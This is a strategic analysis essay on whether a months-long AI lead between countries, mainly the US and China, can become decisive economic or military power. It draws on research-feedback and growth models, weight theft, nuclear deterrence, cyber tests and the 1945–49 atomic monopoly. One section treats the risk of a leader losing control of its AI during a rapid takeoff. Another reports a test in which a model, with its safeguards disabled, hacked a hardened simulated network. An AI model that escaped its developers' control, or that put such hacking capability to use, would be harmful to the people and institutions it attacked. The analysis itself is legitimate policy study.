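A Chinese developer whose model is six months behind has the same help with research that an American developer had six months earlier. Its research would speed up too, which is the main reason the followers in Gan's model eventually reach the same point. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, already matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the code that makes AI experiments run efficiently.

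But when AI is improving quickly, it helps the leader more than the follower. Suppose the leader's AI multiplies its researchers' work by 10 and the follower's older AI multiplies its own by only 4, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose the leader also has 3.5 times as much computing power for experiments, as in Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese laboratories. If labor and experiments matter equally, the leader's research is √(2.5 × 3.5), or about three times, as fast. With equal AI, the same advantage in computing power would make it only 1.9 times as fast. So a feedback loop can turn a lag in models into a difference in research speed, which then adds to the lag.

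More chips would help the follower catch up faster, but published benchmarks wouldn't reveal this during a pause because the capability gap would stay the same. Gan models a pause that begins with the follower six months behind, while both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

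### Theft during a takeoff

A thief who takes the leader's weights closes the gap at once, however fast the leader has been advancing. This makes theft far more valuable during a takeoff, when a single model might contain what would ordinarily be years of progress. The leader may also have to run its models in more places and give more AI agents access to its systems, which creates more opportunities to steal the weights.

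However, stolen models also go out of date faster. In Gan's scenario, the leader makes as much progress in the last three months as in the first 15. A rival that stole the weights three months before the end would still have half the progress to make, with fewer chips than the leader. To keep up, it would have to steal very late or repeatedly. A spy operation that takes a year to succeed would therefore be of little use unless the spies were already inside.

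A leader with superhuman AI hackers can use them to find flaws in its own network before a foreign agency does. But the follower's hacking systems may be only a few months behind, and one mistake by the leader is enough for a theft to succeed, so AI doesn't obviously favor the defender. Given how poor security was in late 2026, theft is probably the best reason to doubt that a takeoff beginning soon would leave one country far ahead. Every improvement in security weakens this reason, including the improvements that people worried about AI safety recommend.

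### Losing control of the lead

A leader also has to be able to control what it builds. Gan's scenario adopts the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe for a full-speed takeoff. It also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the leader crosses in the last three months. Both figures are assumptions, but it is reasonable to place most of the danger late, because the systems are most capable then and developers have the least time to study each one.

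A catastrophe that harms everyone would leave the follower no better off for being behind. A smaller accident could end the leader's lead by forcing it to shut down and retrain its systems, but the accident would still have to be serious. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stops completely at the beginning of the takeoff stays ahead for 12 months, and one that stops at the end stays ahead for 9 to 10 months. Delays of weeks or a few months, like those that had already affected OpenAI, wouldn't change who was in front.

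A leader that slows down to avoid an accident faces a related problem, because a follower that keeps racing can catch up. Gan simulates a rule that limits how much risk the leader may take each month. With no rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing at full speed, the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the rule, because the leader slows down mostly near the end and the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous. The exact numbers depend on the scenario, but they show how a follower can be too far behind to win and still close enough that the leader's caution increases the overall risk.

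## How long does it take to turn an AI lead into economic or military power?

Better AI makes a country richer or stronger only after companies put it to work or armed forces build something with it. The time this takes is the conversion time, and a lead gives a country an advantage only if it lasts longer than that. Suppose China needs eight months to match the best American model, and the United States needs three years to turn that model into a new weapon. By the time the weapon is ready, China will have had equally good AI for 28 months.

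The test slightly understates the leader's advantage, because a follower also needs time to use what it copies. If China also takes three years, it gets its own weapon eight months after the United States does, so the lead in weapons is as short as the lead in models. That lead is worth fighting for only if the leader can do something permanent in those eight months. A long conversion time also gives the follower more time to prepare a defense, or to overtake the leader by adopting the technology faster.

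### Can an economic lead feed on itself?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies to find out when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. Sytsma calls a growing lead a decisive economic advantage. The leader's gains then fund further gains, and the follower can't restore the balance in any useful length of time. The term describes an economic condition and doesn't cover whether the leader could defeat anyone.

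The model has three gaps between leader and follower, all on a logarithmic scale: the quality of their AI (x), how widely each economy uses it (z), and how much hardware each has to run it (h). Once the leader's initial advantage has worn off, the gaps change at these rates:

dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy − ch

The gaps close by themselves, through copying and catch-up investment, at rates a, b and c. The parameter β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much use increases as AI improves. When hardware runs short, the τ term slows adoption and h replaces z in the first equation. The income gap is y, and μ measures how much of it the leader turns into extra hardware.

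A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up AI research so much that a is negative, and the quality gap widens by itself.
- **Development flywheel:** use improves AI and better AI increases use, faster than copying closes the gaps. This requires βρ > ab.
- **Hardware moat:** hardware is scarce, and the leader spends its extra income on more of it. This requires βμ > a(c − μ).

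Suppose each gap closes at 20% a year, which would halve it in about three and a half years. The flywheel then makes the lead grow only if βρ exceeds 0.04, so the lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grows if both are 0.3. The hardware moat depends heavily on μ. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to spending 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, β has to exceed only 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β has to exceed 3.8, far above the highest value he considers plausible.

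Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. To do that, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Length of the initial advantage | Gap eventually closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
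|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 58% |

The "initial advantage" is a period in which outside factors widen the gaps, so it isn't quite the same as a lead in months. Making it eight times as long has no real effect on how often the gap closes, and only widens gaps that would have grown anyway. Whether a lead lasts depends much more on the strength of the feedback than on the size of the head start.

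These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The simulations drew the self-reinforcement of AI quality from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero produce an intelligence explosion, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed one from the start. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were in this group. A gap that large appeared in roughly 78% of the simulations with an explosion and 5% of those without one. A reader who doubts that AI research will feed on itself therefore has reason to expect extreme dominance to be rare, even in a model that assumes AI can replace any human worker and never escapes its owner's control.

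Even when a leader turns an AI lead into a decisive economic advantage, it usually takes years. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* puts the median time to a 100-fold economic gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest case took about three. That gives a follower time to respond. When Sytsma let the follower act after the leader had become five times as rich, a strong effort to slow the leader's research and hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one.

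### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that, with AGI, a country can spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. In the simplest version of the model, output after t years is Y/(1 − kYt), where Y is the starting level and k is a constant.

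If one bloc starts with 60% of world output, its share rises to 86% by the time its economy has grown tenfold. By the time its economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%, because the rest of the world's output has less than tripled.

A country with less than half of world output couldn't do this alone, since the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it has more than half. But its own share could grow. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

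Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer when arguing that an AI leader could outgrow the rest of the world. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German manufacturers could use American AI to design better robots and then build them in Germany, where each generation of robots would build the next. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The leader would have to keep this up while its own companies lost sales.

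The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. That divergence took generations, so the comparison is little help in judging what a country can do with a lead of a few months.

### Adoption may matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, even if they neither invented it nor lead in it. Germany had the best chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it used machine tools across many industries and trained the engineers to run them. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses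 made wider use of computers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, and argue that people and organizations limit the speed of adoption. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

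If AI follows this pattern, turning a lead into power will take decades, and a follower that adopts AI well can overtake a leader that invents more. It is unclear whether China is such a follower. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than its research output suggests.

The historical cases are weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job. A company doesn't have to redesign its offices to hire a remote worker, and it might not have to for an AI worker either. AI can also help write the software and train the staff needed to adopt it. Adoption will therefore probably take far less than forty years.

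A few months is probably too short to turn an AI lead into economic or military power. Smartphones took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, according to the figures Sytsma used to calibrate his model. Data centers take from 15 months to five and a half years to build, and chip factories two and a half to six and a half years. Even the fastest data center takes longer than the eight months to a year that China probably needed to match the best American model of mid-2026. A leader can use its existing data centers straight away, but it can't build many new ones before its rival has a similar model.

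Slow adoption leaves a country further behind when growth is faster, as Coefficient Giving points out in an analysis of developing countries. If two economies follow the same path five years apart and grow at 3% a year, the one ahead is 16% richer. At 30% a year, it is 3.7 times as rich. A country that copies models quickly but adopts them five years late could therefore fall far behind economically, even if its models are just as advanced.

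### From a model to a weapon

Military conversion adds several steps after the AI has produced a good design:

1. Engineers build a prototype and fix what doesn't work.
2. They test it in realistic conditions.
3. The government pays for production, and contractors build factories and find materials.
4. The factories make enough weapons to matter.
5. The armed forces work out tactics, train people and practice using the weapon alongside everything else they have.

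The Manhattan Project took almost three years from its creation in August 1942 to the first atomic test, even with enormous resources and wartime urgency. The F-35 fighter took nearly 14 years from the main development contract to the first operational squadron. Small drones take much less time to develop, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have changed their drone designs within weeks.

AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a weapon takes 60 months to field: 24 for design, 12 for testing, 18 for production and 6 for training. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls only to about 38 months.

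In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon adds that each step involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. He expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country makes its defense industry radically more efficient, and he thinks a country's ability to do that depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

### Would the weapons defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

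Fearon argues more broadly that even a country that turned an AI lead into economic or military power would gain less from it than people expect. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade. Before nuclear weapons, a much richer country could usually build a larger army and win. Now a weaker country with nuclear weapons can respond to a conventional defeat by raising the risk of nuclear war, so the result also depends on which side cares more about what is at stake.

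To escape nuclear deterrence, the country leading in AI would need either a nearly perfect missile defense or a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and it couldn't be sure that its chance against each target was as high as 99%.

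The rival can also make the task harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, or moving weapons at random. If missile defenses improved, the rival could deliver bombs by other means, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defense. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might work, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

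The best reply is that AI could make weapons much cheaper and speed up their development. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that first strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can't afford to stop every missile. If AI does most of the engineering, an interceptor might cost $100,000, and the country with the AI lead could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit, as well as radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale thinks such cost reductions could arrive by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* adds that nuclear deterrence has survived because new weapons appeared slowly enough for rivals to adapt, and that self-improving AI might not leave them enough time.

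This is a serious answer to the claim that a disarming strike is too complex ever to work, but it requires the rival's costs to stay high for years. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, so the missile would still cost a tenth as much. A follower less than a year behind would get the same savings long before the leader could finish its satellites and interceptors. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead of several years, or a short lead that grows into one.

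Nuclear weapons don't protect everything a country cares about. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country with far better AI to win proxy wars, while its nuclear-armed rivals remain safe from invasion. Fearon makes a similar exception for disputed territory. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and he accepts that a delay in the American response could matter there. A short military lead is worth most in a limited war like this, because the leader might win before its rival catches up.

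### The cyber route

Hacking is by far the fastest way to turn an AI lead into power, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. An intelligence service could start using a better hacking model on the day it got one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how much difference a new model can make. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was designed to be secure and whose design specialists reviewed. Unlike many test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute admitted that it had not expected such fast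 progress (Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team probably mattered most. Although the slightly older GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting into networks, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that it passed only 52% of tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol, and did not break into fully hardened targets.

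Whether a short lead in hacking is enough depends on the defender's speed too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a simple model of this for what they call the polarity problem: whether one superintelligent AI or several will end up shaping the future. The model also works for countries. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time the follower needs to prepare a defense, and L the follower's lag. The follower can't begin its defense until it has the necessary AI, so the attack succeeds if

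A < L + D.

In their example, A is 100, D is 50 and L is 51. If these are days, the follower's defense would be ready on day 101, one day after the attack. If both sides had fewer resources and attack and defense each took 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150 and the defense would be ready on day 126. The follower would then survive with the same 51-day lag.

Rearranging the inequality shows how long the lag must be for an attack to work. All values in the table after the first row are invented.

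| Case | Attack time | Defense time | Attack succeeds if the lag is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example | 100 days | 50 days | 50 days |
| Hacking systems that take long to repair | 1 month | 6 months | No lag needed |
| Hacking systems that defenders repair quickly | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Building a system to disarm a nuclear power | 8 years | 3 years | 5 years |

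With a lag of eight months, both hacking attacks succeed, but the attempt to disarm a nuclear power fails because it needs more than four additional years. In the second row, the follower repairs its systems more slowly than the leader can attack them, so it loses even if diffusion gives it equally good AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers often have this advantage, because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. But the advantage can disappear when defenders invest heavily. Suppose an attacker finds five flaws at random. If the defender has already fixed half of the flaws in its systems, there is a 3% chance that it has fixed all five. If it has fixed 99% of them, the chance is 95%. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to new models. It is also a reason for defenders to start fixing flaws now with the models they have, as Britain's National Cyber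 Security Centre in effect urged after the Zero Energy test (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The model leaves out most of what restrains real governments. It has only one round, so nobody can retaliate, and an attack either disables the victim permanently or does nothing. Victims can usually repair the damage from real cyberattacks. Fearon also notes that if both sides are good at hacking, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

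The most dangerous use of a hacking lead may be to gain time for slower routes to power. Delaney describes a leader that interferes with its rivals' AI projects while it builds up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. If its lead were eight months and its new weapons took three years, it would have to hold its rival back for another 28 months. That would take repeated attacks on a nuclear-armed country, which would have plenty of time to notice and respond.

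### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

People often compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb, though Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how useful the comparison is. The bomb is still a real case of a country that had a large technological lead and feared a rival.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. The Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies had passed on. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so the American monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six. Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium.

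The United States also needed time to turn its nuclear monopoly into usable power. It had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

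The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, before the United States had enough bombs to win a war with them. The arsenal passed 400 bombs in 1951 and 800 in 1952. Espionage shortened the monopoly by one or two years, which would have been the most valuable part of the lead.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any unfriendly country that began building a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

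The small arsenal and the threat to western Europe are two reasons no attack followed. President Truman and many other Americans also thought that starting such a war would be wrong. Officials also believed they had more time, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. This restraint was partly luck, because a government that overestimates its lead feels less pressure to use it.

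The comparison fails because a short AI lead is less useful than the atomic monopoly was. A stolen bomb design took years to turn into a bomb, whereas a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model at once. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until 1949, while China's AI in 2026 is only months behind. China can also already retaliate with nuclear weapons, which gives the United States a much stronger reason for restraint than it had in the 1940s.

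AI can help design both better AI and the factories that make weapons, whereas having atomic bombs in 1945 did not help the United States make more of them. An AI leader might therefore extend its lead while also shortening the time it takes to turn that lead into economic or military power.
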